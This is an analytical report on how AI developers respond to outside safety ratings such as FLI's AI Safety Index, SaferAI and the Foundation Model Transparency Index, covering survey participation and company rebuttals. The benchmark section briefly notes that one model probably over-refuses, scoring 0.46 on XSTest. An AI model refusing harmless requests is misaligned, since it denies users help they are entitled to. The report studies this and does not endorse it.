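# How AI developers respond to external safety ratings, and whether the ratings change what they do

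## The ratings and what it would mean for them to have influence

An external AI safety rating is a grade, score or ranking of AI developers published by an outside body, usually a non-profit or a university group. Developers are the companies that build large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Some ratings cover how well a developer guards against serious harm from its models, and others cover only how much it tells the public.

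Ratings of this kind began to appear in 2023, when governments relied mostly on promises. The White House secured voluntary safety commitments from fifteen AI companies that year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them. Raters have since done some of that monitoring. They cannot fine a developer or block a model's release, so a rating can have an effect only through how people inside or outside the company react to it.

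### Four raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology, began rating AI developers in 2024, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition. Seven outside experts give nine developers letter grades in six domains, which range from current harms to preparation for existential risk, and FLI averages the results. The domains are divided into 37 indicators, the individual items on which developers are judged, such as whether a developer publishes a whistleblowing policy. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts. The experts work from company documents, benchmark results, press reports and answers to a 35-question survey that FLI e-mailed to the companies on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before grading began. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the published method describes no other consultation with the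 companies.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, now rates only safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, a number of developers promised to publish one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for a subject the text never mentions to 100% for the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower score than "we will". Research papers and model cards (the technical summaries that accompany a new model) do not count, although SaferAI's first round, in 2024, covered every public document. In the process the paper describes, researchers score the frameworks and then check one another's scores, with no stage for comments from the companies.

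The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures what developers disclose rather than safety as such. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point for disclosing a particular fact about the developer's main model, such as where the training data came from, how much energy the training run used, or which outside parties tested the model before release. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked developers to report on all 100 indicators within four weeks, and searched public sources for some that sent no report. In the response phase that followed, every scored company, whether or not it had sent a report, could see its draft scores and correct them or add information. Companies had a week for a first reply, and many went on to long e-mail exchanges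 and video meetings. They also saw the finished reports before publication. None of the other three raters describes nearly as much contact with companies.

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard run by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described it as unfunded and unaffiliated. He collected actions that developers should take for safety, such as letting third parties test models for dangerous capabilities, and used public information to evaluate several developers against the list. Neither that post nor *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a rebuilt version, mentions asking the companies for information or comment. In the later post, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

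These four ratings are not fully independent. FLI takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, and it builds on AI Lab Watch's tracking of published safety research. Both SaferAI and FLI look for an executive risk officer, so a developer that appoints one could be responding to either rating or to neither.

Other ratings assess models rather than companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a Safety Index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. FLI uses some benchmark results like these in one of its domains, but on their own they show little about how the company selling a model makes decisions.

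### How a grade could reach a decision

Ratings could most obviously influence developers through their reputations. A business choosing a supplier, or an engineer with two job offers, can compare grades in a minute, whereas SaferAI's researchers had to read more than a hundred pages of frameworks to produce theirs. Stelling and colleagues expect developers to respond most where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Comparison with rivals may matter more than the grade itself. On the Future of Life Institute's page for its summer 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, speaks of driving a "race to the top" among AI companies. *Competition, Collaboration, and Corporate Accountability Rankings*, an essay by people who had ranked companies in an earlier campaign, says that relative scores "fired up the competitive instincts" of firms whose absolute scores were all poor. The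 essay explains the mechanism well but is weak evidence for it, because the rankers were judging their own ranking.

A rating can give company staff who already want a change an argument for it. Stelling and colleagues note that when one developer commits to a measure, it becomes harder for people at other companies to claim that the measure is impractical. A safety manager who wants outside audits can show her superiors that a rival has promised them and that her own company scored zero on that item. The FMTI gives staff an opportunity to make such arguments, since a developer preparing its report has to gather facts from several teams and decide which facts to release. Outsiders will rarely see this influence, because a company that changes its policy after an internal dispute has little reason to announce that it did so because of a rating.

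Ratings also come with advice on good practice, which can influence a developer even if no customer or journalist reads the grade. SaferAI gives 780 scores, one for each developer on each criterion, and attaches a specific suggestion to each score. FLI lists ways for each company to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort", though these include building a substantial safety team. A rater can also advise a developer directly. SaferAI helped write one of the twelve frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42. If G42's framework resembles SaferAI's criteria, the collaboration is a better explanation than the score.

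Lancaster University Management School's *54 Degrees Issue 24* warns that companies ranked on social and environmental matters may come to treat the ranking as the goal, rather than the improvement it was meant to bring about. Stelling and colleagues concede a similar risk in their own work, that public assessment may tempt developers to make strong commitments mainly for show.

Press attention strengthens the reputational route, because a rating that nobody reports has little influence on customers. Stein-Perlman wrote that his original goal "involved getting attention", but that weeks before the launch he had realised he was not on track to get it. He thought a version built for attention would need the backing of a credible organisation, scoring by recognisable experts and criteria that more people could agree on. He expected somebody else to produce one soon, and FLI's first index, which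 had an expert panel, followed later the same year.

An older rating shows how a rater may expect these routes to work together. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and free expression since 2015. In *Our Theory of Change*, it expects journalists to report the results, activists to campaign with them, investors to raise them with management, and companies to improve their disclosures and policies under the combined pressure. Some research supports part of this chain. Kogen, in a 2024 study that Wang and colleagues summarise, reviewed the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about the 2018 index. She concluded that the index had given social movements information they could understand, publicise and adapt, but this does not by itself show that companies changed what they did.

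The last route is legislation. Legislators can borrow a rater's criteria when they draft a bill, or treat low scores as a sign that voluntary promises have failed. Wan and colleagues name policymakers among the "other agents of change" they hope to support, along with journalists, clients, consumers and investors. Legislation is slow, but it can affect even a developer that ignores surveys and grades.

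### Influence as a difference

Influence here means the difference between what a developer did and what it would have done without the rating. Nobody can observe the latter, which is called the counterfactual. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with the White House commitments. They urged companies to publish reports on what they had done, partly to clarify whether the companies had changed their actions from what they would have done anyway.

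A developer can change a policy soon after a rating without the rating having caused the change. In an invented case, a developer receives a failing grade in July, partly because it has no public whistleblowing policy. It publishes one in August, and a newspaper credits the grade. But the company's lawyers had written the policy in March and scheduled it for August, because a new state law required it by September. The same text would have appeared on the same day without the rating, so the rating had no influence. If the grade had led the lawyers to add an anonymous reporting channel that the March draft lacked, the rating would have influenced only that addition.

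Legal deadlines are an important rival explanation for changes that follow a rating, because the ratings and the laws cover much of the same ground. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to supply safety frameworks to regulators, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. For each domain, FLI gives its experts a list of the relevant provisions in the Code, SB 53 and newer laws from New York and Illinois. A developer that only complies with these requirements will therefore tend to be rated better too. New requirements are also still arriving. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House body called the SI Force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In July, FLI had advised Google DeepMind to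 establish an independent audit and Meta to set up auditing of its safety framework. If either company names an auditor in January, the deadline will be a likelier cause than FLI's advice, even though the advice came first.

Under this definition, a developer that changes nothing may also have been strongly influenced, if it would otherwise have dropped a policy but kept it for fear of a worse grade. Influence can also precede publication, because a company that receives a survey in April can act before the grades appear. The amount of influence also depends on which ratings we imagine removing. If only FLI's index were gone, SaferAI's criteria would still give developers reason to do much the same things, so one rating might make almost no difference by itself even if the ratings together make a considerable one.

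### From replying to changing practice

The changes a developer might make in response to a rating also vary greatly in significance. Whistleblowing is a useful example because FLI has separate indicators for nearly all of the following responses, which are ordered from least to most significant. A developer can reply to the rater's survey, which asks for information that is not public. It can publish a whistleblowing policy it already has. It can change the written policy, for example by extending protection to employees who report dangers from AI models. Or it can change its practice, so that an employee who reports such a danger keeps her job and somebody looks into the report.

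The later changes in this order matter more for safety but are harder to observe. A rater knows at once whether a company has returned a survey. Practice is harder to check because it happens inside the company, and disclosure, meaning what the company makes public about its conduct, is an unreliable guide to what it does.

A rating based on what a developer publishes can be too low or too high. Some developers take precautions they don't publish, at times for good reason. Wang and colleagues observe that a company may keep quiet about how it protects its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because the details would help a thief. Other developers don't do what they have said they would. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Even a promise that the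 developer keeps may do little for safety. SaferAI's criteria cover whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a developer can earn marks for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything before release. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

A better score is therefore primarily evidence about a developer's documents. A developer that publishes an existing practice to gain a point has responded to the rating without immediately making its models safer. Still, changes in documents can lead to changes in practice. Ranking Digital Rights points out that researchers can test whether a company follows a published policy, and that fear of a public discrepancy gives the company a reason to fix it. Legal penalties can strengthen that pressure.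 SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, so a sentence added to please a rater could later bind the company, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

The evidence on influence starts with what anyone can count or read: which developers answer the surveys, what they say about their grades, and what they disclose during a rating. It then covers changes in scores between editions, followed by individual policy changes. Policy changes call for process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case by looking at its dates, its specific content, rival causes and statements from those involved. The evidence then turns to studies that compare rated companies with similar unrated ones to estimate what would have happened without the ratings, and ends with the record of how the press and governments have used the ratings.

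## Which companies answer the raters' questions

Only two of the four main raters, FLI and the FMTI team, ask companies questions. FLI grades a company whether or not it returns the survey. The FMTI team has changed its approach with each edition. Wan and colleagues report that in 2023 the team scored ten companies from public information and then let them contest the results. In 2024 it required companies to submit their own reports. In 2025 it asked for reports again but also scored six companies that had sent none.

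The table shows every company that FLI has rated and four that only the FMTI has rated. "Links only" means the company pointed FLI to material it had already published instead of answering the questions. A dash means the company was not in that edition.

| Company | FLI, Dec 2024 | FLI, July 2025 | FLI, Dec 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | FMTI 2024 | FMTI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refused | Answered | Answered | Answered | Report | Report |
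| Anthropic | Links only | No answer | Answered | Answered | Report | No report |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the FMTI) | Links only | No answer | Answered | Answered | Report | Report |
| Meta | Links only | No answer | No answer | Answered | Report | Report |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | No answer | – | No report |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered | – | No reply |
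| DeepSeek | – | No answer | No answer | No answer | – | No report |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No answer | No answer | – | No report |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No answer | Report | No report |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | – | – | – | – | Report | Report |

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), only xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered the questions in the first edition. OpenAI "decided not to support this project". Of the six companies that FLI has rated in all four editions, two answered in December 2024, three in July 2025 and five in each edition since. The number stayed at five in July 2026 because Meta began to answer and xAI stopped. No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026, when FLI's home page still listed the July edition.

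FLI's publicity has overstated how new this participation was. In FLI's press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". But FLI's record for July 2025 lists responses from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, and two of those three had also answered in 2024. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, and they are the only companies whose completion of the survey FLI counted as progress in the December report. "For the first time" is correct only if it means that five companies had never before answered in the same edition.

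The number of companies submitting reports to the FMTI fell from 14 of the 19 that the team approached in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025. All seven had taken part the year before, so the index lost half of its earlier participants and gained no new ones. The companies that dropped out may not all have refused, because the 2025 edition left out developers that had released no model that year. Wan and colleagues also mention that one earlier participant, Aleph Alpha, had changed its business model dramatically.

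### Why companies decline

Seven companies declined to take part in the FMTI in 2025: 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. Stability AI and Zhipu did not reply. (Wan and colleagues count ten companies that took no part but name only these nine.) They report three of the reasons they heard, without naming the companies. One company did not see itself as an AI developer. Another thought this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

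The results count against the objection about business customers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all focus on such customers, and they submitted reports and received the three highest scores. Lack of time is a more plausible objection, because only nine of the 100 indicators in 2025 were the same as the year before, so a company could not just resubmit its old report.

FLI's reports do not explain why some companies leave its survey unanswered, including why OpenAI refused in 2024 and why xAI stopped after answering three surveys. Mistral complained publicly in July 2026 that the index penalises open models, but the complaint did not explain why it left the survey unanswered.

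Whether a company replies also depends on which rater is asking. In mid-2025 Google and Meta prepared FMTI reports but did not answer FLI's survey, while xAI and Zhipu answered the survey and sent the FMTI nothing. Anthropic answered FLI in 2026 after sending the FMTI no report in 2025, but this is weaker evidence because it answered neither rater in mid-2025 and may simply have become more willing to reply since then.

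This may be partly because the FMTI asks about training data and computing power, which most companies keep to themselves, whereas FLI asks mainly about policies and testing. But a company can submit an FMTI report and still disclose almost nothing on these subjects. OpenAI submitted one and earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs.

### What the survey asks and what companies write

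The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey has four parts. Sixteen questions cover whistleblowing, such as whether the company's policy is public, which concerns staff may report, and whether their contracts could deter them from speaking about safety. Six cover outside testing before release, including who tested the model, how much access they had, and who controlled publication of the results. Three cover the company's internal use of its models, and nine cover safety frameworks, research teams and emergency plans. These total 34, but FLI's description of its method gives 35. Most questions are multiple choice, and companies may skip any of them. FLI publishes all the answers after grading and asks companies not to include confidential information.

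Some answers supplied facts that FLI could hardly have found elsewhere. When FLI asked whether independent organisations had tested its model for dangerous capabilities before release, Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such tests, which companies rarely announce. OpenAI had published a safety framework by the end of 2024, but in 2026 it said it was still implementing its framework. It also disclosed that it had not tested a version of GPT-5.5 trained to excel at a dangerous task, such as designing a biological agent. It explained that it does not release the model's weights and had already tested versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

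Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release, and that the model card summary did not mention them. It still ticked the option for companies that describe all such changes in their documentation, explaining that a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had done so. FLI's table repeats the text about Gemini in OpenAI's column, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's answer is missing.

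The 2026 survey also included more detailed questions than before about ties between companies and their outside testers. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as having no financial ties to it. It left three other testers, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, off that list but said they had no ties to its governance. Google DeepMind said that it pays outside testers but that payment does not depend on their conclusions. Both companies acknowledged that they make the final decision about what to include on outside tests in their own model documentation. Anthropic and Meta had also used outside testers but left the question about ties blank.

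Other answers repeated what the company had already published. On outside testing, Anthropic named one tester, the UK AI Security Institute, and one subject, cyber risks, and otherwise referred readers to its model documentation and website. When FLI asked whether companies must notify the authorities about a model too dangerous to deploy, Google DeepMind quoted a paragraph of its published framework. OpenAI used the final comment box to describe its grants for mental-health research, its policy papers on economic growth and child safety, and its reward programme for people who find security flaws, mostly with links. Such answers save FLI's experts some searching but are little evidence of whether the survey leads companies to disclose information they would otherwise have kept private.

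Some companies replied to questions without giving the information requested. Meta said that its full whistleblowing policy is not public. Asked why, it wrote only that all staff can read the policy and that its code of conduct contains a summary. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their safety frameworks into effect, but neither named the missing parts or gave a date for them, although the question asks for both. When FLI asked how many technical staff work on safety research teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams or linked to them, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

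Z.ai and Google DeepMind skipped the rest of the whistleblowing section by choosing an option for companies whose policies had not changed since the previous year. For Z.ai, this may mean it still has no public policy, because the same report advises the company to establish and publicise one.

The answers in the first edition were less polished. When FLI asked about an internal audit team, xAI replied, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening." xAI also said that it had no safety team yet but was starting interviews, and that it would write up whistleblower protections soon. Zhipu reported that its information security centre had 50 people, 48 of whom worked on content security. But it answered "Not convenient to disclose" to questions about its board and the level of risk at which it would restrict access to a model. Neither company explained how it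 would align a superintelligent AI or said what probability of catastrophe would make it pause development. The 2026 survey does not include the question about pausing.

### What a reply is worth

FLI rewards companies for answering. In 2024 it lowered the transparency grade of companies that did not engage with the survey by one step, such as from C to C-. In the 2026 edition, engagement is instead one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, which is one of six domains. If an expert weighted all ten indicators equally, a reply would determine a sixtieth of the overall score, or about 0.07 points on a scale that ends at 4.3. A difference that small would rarely affect a company's rank, although Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which had not answered.

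The indirect reward could be larger, because answers also provide evidence for other indicators. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited Google DeepMind with better governance because it had shared details of its whistleblower policy. In July 2026 FLI credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". Z.ai had ticked every item on the survey's list of emergency measures, including a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. FLI accepted these answers without verifying them.

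FLI's scorecard has a row for survey responses beneath the grades, so readers can also see which companies didn't answer. In each of the last two editions, the five companies that answered took the top five places. Meta rose from sixth to fourth when it began answering, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh when it stopped. The survey indicator probably has too little weight to explain these moves. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and companies with more to show may be more willing to reply. Still, an executive looking at the rankings could easily conclude that answering improves a company's place.

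### Whether replying shows influence

Max Tegmark of FLI sees the replies as a sign that the index is working. He told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026), that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He added that companies had at first shown little or no interest but that more than half now took part, which he said "shows that they care".

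His numbers are roughly right. Two of six companies answered the first survey, and five of nine answered the latest. But the share was higher in December 2025, when five of eight answered, so the growth in participation has at least paused.

The survey must have led to at least some internal discussion. Somebody at OpenAI had to collect answers about contracts with outside testers and the monitoring of its coding agents, and FLI sends each company a link that colleagues can share while they fill in the survey. The FMTI had a similar effect in 2024, when, according to Wan and colleagues, companies developed internal processes to prepare their reports. But half of the companies that submitted reports that year sent none the next year.

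A discussion counts as influence only if it changed a decision. Axios reports no such decision and names no company where a discussion took place. FLI is in direct contact with the companies, so Tegmark may know of examples he cannot share. But he leads the organisation that runs the survey, and nobody else can test his claim without an example.

There is little evidence that replying to the surveys shows a company cares about safety. In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ratings, the two companies that answered came fourth and fifth out of six. Anthropic received the best grade after sending only links, and it did not answer the next survey. xAI answered three surveys in a row. It told FLI in 2024 that it was starting interviews for a safety team, but in July 2026 FLI found no evidence that it had a meaningful one.

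Four of the five companies that answered FLI's survey in 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had, by FLI's account, weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Sabina Nong, who led FLI's collection of evidence, expects companies to "take back their promises more and more" (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). The four companies might have retreated further without FLI's index, but nothing in their survey answers suggests this.

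xAI's withdrawal and the FMTI's lost participants count against Tegmark's reading too, though less heavily. xAI is one company and gave no public reason. The FMTI asks different questions and demands much more work, so a company could care about safety and still decline.

The replies may also have simpler explanations than concern about safety. The first survey had 85 questions, and the 2026 survey has fewer than half as many. Companies now have more documents to draw on, partly because of new laws and codes, and can sometimes answer with a link. For instance, when asked about its plan for keeping advanced AI safe, Anthropic linked to its compliance framework of February 2026. Companies may also want to avoid being the only one that doesn't reply. In December 2025, Meta was the only American company in the index that did not.

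The survey's most plausible influence so far is on whether companies complete it. In the December 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the next survey. Of the three, only Meta did.

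## What companies say about their grades

When a rating comes out, journalists usually ask the companies for comment, so even a developer that left the survey blank gets another chance to respond. Most replies are short. Some companies say nothing or speak generally about their commitment to safety. Others call the rating incomplete, object to its method, dispute a fact or dismiss it. Companies can also advertise good scores, though there is little evidence that they do.

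### Silence and reassurance

Five of the eight companies in FLI's December 2025 edition had not replied to Reuters's requests for comment: Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). Anthropic and Z.ai had answered FLI's own survey for that edition, so not replying to Reuters did not mean they were ignoring FLI. A company that ranks first may also stay silent. Anthropic had the highest grade in that edition, and it did not immediately respond to TIME in July 2025, when it came first in both the FLI and SaferAI ratings.

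A company that appears silent in one news report may have responded to another outlet. xAI sent Reuters a three-word reply in December 2025, but The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* (2025) listed xAI among the companies it had contacted and quoted no response.

FLI criticised OpenAI for ambiguous safety thresholds, lobbying against state safety laws and too little independent oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the company invests heavily in safety research, builds strong safeguards and tests its models "both internally and with independent experts". The testing with independent experts relates slightly to the criticism about oversight, but the spokesperson did not mention the thresholds or the lobbying.

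Google's reply to the same edition reads differently depending on how much of it a news outlet quoted. Reuters quoted only a promise to "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". The Independent printed a similar sentence and another in which Google pointed to its published Frontier Safety Framework, which readers can check. But pointing to the framework doesn't answer FLI's criticism, because FLI's experts had already considered it.

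### Google DeepMind's claim that the ratings were incomplete

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind a score of 20% and FLI gave it a C- on the same day in July 2025. A company spokesperson told TIME that both reports had left out some of the company's safety work and some of the industry's benchmarks.

SaferAI's rating covers only safety frameworks by design. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but scored comparatively low because its policies contained few solid commitments. The narrow scope may also have lowered Google's rank. Google came second in SaferAI's 2024 round, which covered every public document, but fell behind OpenAI and Meta in 2025. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google's earlier score had been twice Meta's. But SaferAI also made its method more detailed between the rounds, so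 the change in scope may not explain the whole fall.

A rating can be incomplete and still be right about what it covers. SaferAI measured what companies had committed to do, and good research doesn't commit a company to delaying a dangerous model. Google DeepMind's statement to TIME didn't rebut the score, because it didn't name any commitment that SaferAI had missed.

The complaint is weaker against the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose index covers research, governance and benchmark results as well as frameworks. FLI also says that Google DeepMind did not answer its survey. If FLI overlooked some of the company's work, this was partly because the company had not reported it. Google DeepMind answered the next survey, and its grade rose only from C- to C. Other things changed in the five months between the two grades, but the small rise suggests that the company's record was not much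 better than FLI had judged it to be without the survey answers.

### Mistral's complaint about open models

In July 2026 FLI ranked Mistral last of nine companies and gave it an F. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. The company publishes the weights of its leading model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Mistral argued that its business customers can therefore "build in the specific safety controls their context requires".

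The definitions of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) 37 indicators show that one plainly counts against releasing model weights. It covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safety training through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can keep its filters in place, but it has far less control once the weights are public. FLI recorded that Mistral's weights had "no tamper-resistant safeguards". Watermarking, which marks AI output so that others can detect it, is also harder with open weights because users can remove the code that adds the mark.

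A third indicator, user privacy, favours Mistral because companies earn credit for models that customers can run on their own machines. FLI's row on private hosting appears to have no entry for Mistral, so the experts may have overlooked credit that Mistral deserved.

DeepSeek and Z.ai also release the weights of their leading models, and they did better than Mistral on all four sets of benchmark results. This weakens another objection Mistral could make, that the results show how its model behaves without any controls that customers add.

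| Benchmark results used by FLI in 2026 | Mistral | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Five companies with closed leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Center for AI Safety collection (lower is better) | 69.3 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 34.8 to 57.7 |

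The largest gap is on AIR-Bench, which contains 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. Mistral's model refused about 40% of them. Z.ai's refused 94%, more than any closed model, but it probably refuses too much. It scored 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, while Mistral's scored 0.94. DeepSeek's model refused 78% of the AIR-Bench requests and scored 0.90 on XSTest, so an open model can evidently refuse far more harmful requests than Mistral's does and remain useful.

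The other 30 indicators do not depend on whether a company releases its weights. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies and responses to incidents, among other things. Mistral could do or publish nearly everything they require and still release its models. Meta had a safety framework in July 2025, when its leading models were still open, and SaferAI scored it slightly above Google DeepMind's. Open release does make a few of the indicators harder to satisfy. For example, a developer can't promise to withdraw a dangerous model if thousands of people already have copies.

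Openness explains little of Mistral's grade. If an expert weighted the nine current-harms indicators equally, the fine-tuning indicator would be worth at most 0.08 points overall. Mistral finished 0.14 points behind DeepSeek, which faces the same penalty. If FLI had dropped the current-harms domain, Mistral would still have had four Fs and a D- in the other five domains.

Mistral made a better argument in the second half of its statement, telling Axios that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on their power. None of the 37 indicators measures this, and FLI lists the concentration of power among the harms its benchmarks don't capture. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, went further that September, arguing that companies were using the debate over AI safety to obscure failures in how they develop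 and deploy powerful systems, according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Mensch was not discussing a rating, but his remarks suggest that Mistral disagrees with FLI about which dangers matter most, and fairer treatment of open weights would not settle that disagreement.

Axios objected instead that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. FLI concedes that graders' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two harsh graders caused a low result.

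### Model builders against the transparency index

People who build open models had made a more detailed case against the first FMTI in October 2023. Lambert and three co-authors set it out in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that develops open models, published a corrected version. The critics had an interest in the result because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models in the index, or belonged to organisations that had.

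The critics mainly objected that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. BLOOM-Z was a research model that anyone could download, and they counted more than ten indicators that made no sense for it. For one, its makers had to report how many people the model affected, which they had no way to know. BLOOM-Z also lost points for lacking policies on the use and sale of customer data, although it was not a commercial service. GPT-4 received 48% even though OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it made the model, and the critics wrote that it deserved zero by researchers' standards.

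They also found plain errors. The index's team had marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although the paper linked from its documentation named the owner. They calculated that BLOOM-Z should have scored 85%, while no company in the index scored more than 54%. The 85% figure depends on the critics' judgement of their own project, and the earlier version of their critique put it at 87%.

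The index's makers replied to several of these points in correspondence that the critics quote. They said they would award the points on customer data to any developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything they might be accused of. The makers also listed six indicators on which a developer earns points by releasing weights. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. The critics had overlooked the remaining indicator, for full access to the model, and apologised in the corrected version.

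The index's makers agreed with Lambert that open developers did far better on the details of training, but they had deliberately defined transparency more broadly to include what happens after release. The two sides largely agreed on what the index measured but disagreed on whether "transparency" was a fair name for it. The name matters because a reader who sees only the totals would conclude that GPT-4 was nearly as open as models that anyone could inspect.

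Later editions moved some way towards the critics' description. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the latest indicators to focus on AI companies rather than just their technologies, and raised the standard for a point so that companies have to disclose something useful. The critics had also complained that the first edition did not show how much companies' private objections changed the scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) did at least count the new disclosures companies made during scoring. The team may have had other reasons for these changes.

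The critics also predicted that the index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which rich companies would hire staff to write something about every indicator and small ones would fall behind. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had itself acknowledged that companies can turn transparency into a game. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, does not support the prediction about size, since Writer and AI21 Labs finished in the top three and are both much smaller than Google or Meta. But they and IBM, the other company in the top three, all focus on business customers, which fits the critics' view that the index rewards well-documented commercial products.

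### Google's dispute over child safety

None of the company statements to TIME, Reuters, Euronews, the Independent or Axios corrects a specific fact in a rating by FLI or SaferAI, though FLI's 2026 report contains entries that companies could have questioned. It shows a score of 0.00 for Google's Gemini on a test of social bias, but the overall average beside it matches the average of the other four tests, so the zero probably reflects a failed test run. It also lists survey answers about emergency measures under Alibaba Cloud, which had not returned the survey; the answers are probably Z.ai's. Companies may have raised such errors privately.

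Google has publicly disputed facts in a rating of one of its products. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, rated two versions of the Gemini chatbot "High Risk", one for children under 13 and one for teenagers, in *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025). It concluded that both appeared to be the adult product with extra safety features. Google told the news site TechCrunch that some items in the report were not available to accounts for under-18s (Business Standard, 2025). It had not seen the testers' questions, so it could not say exactly where they had gone wrong. It also said it had added safeguards after Common Sense Media identified problem responses, which was a partial admission that the testers were right.

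A second dispute followed in July 2026, when Common Sense Media rated the AI answers in Google Search an "unacceptable risk" to children. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), researchers ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds, and the search features failed all five of the group's tests for severe harm. Google replied that the prompts did not reflect typical use and that many of the results could not be reproduced, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026).

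Google's first point means that the rating can't show how often children receive bad answers in ordinary use, but it does not refute the rating. Children in crisis are not typical users of a search engine, yet a safety test has to include them because a bad answer does them the most harm. The second point would be more damaging if it were confirmed. But AI answers vary between attempts, and Google can change the product at any time, so a good answer in July does not prove that an earlier search produced one. Someone independent of both organisations would have to repeat the searches, ideally many times each.

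Google probably had more reason to dispute this rating than a C from FLI, because schools and parents choose products for children and can act immediately on an "unacceptable risk" label. A company can also contest the individual claims in a product test more easily than a letter grade averaged from several experts' opinions.

### Dismissal and promotion

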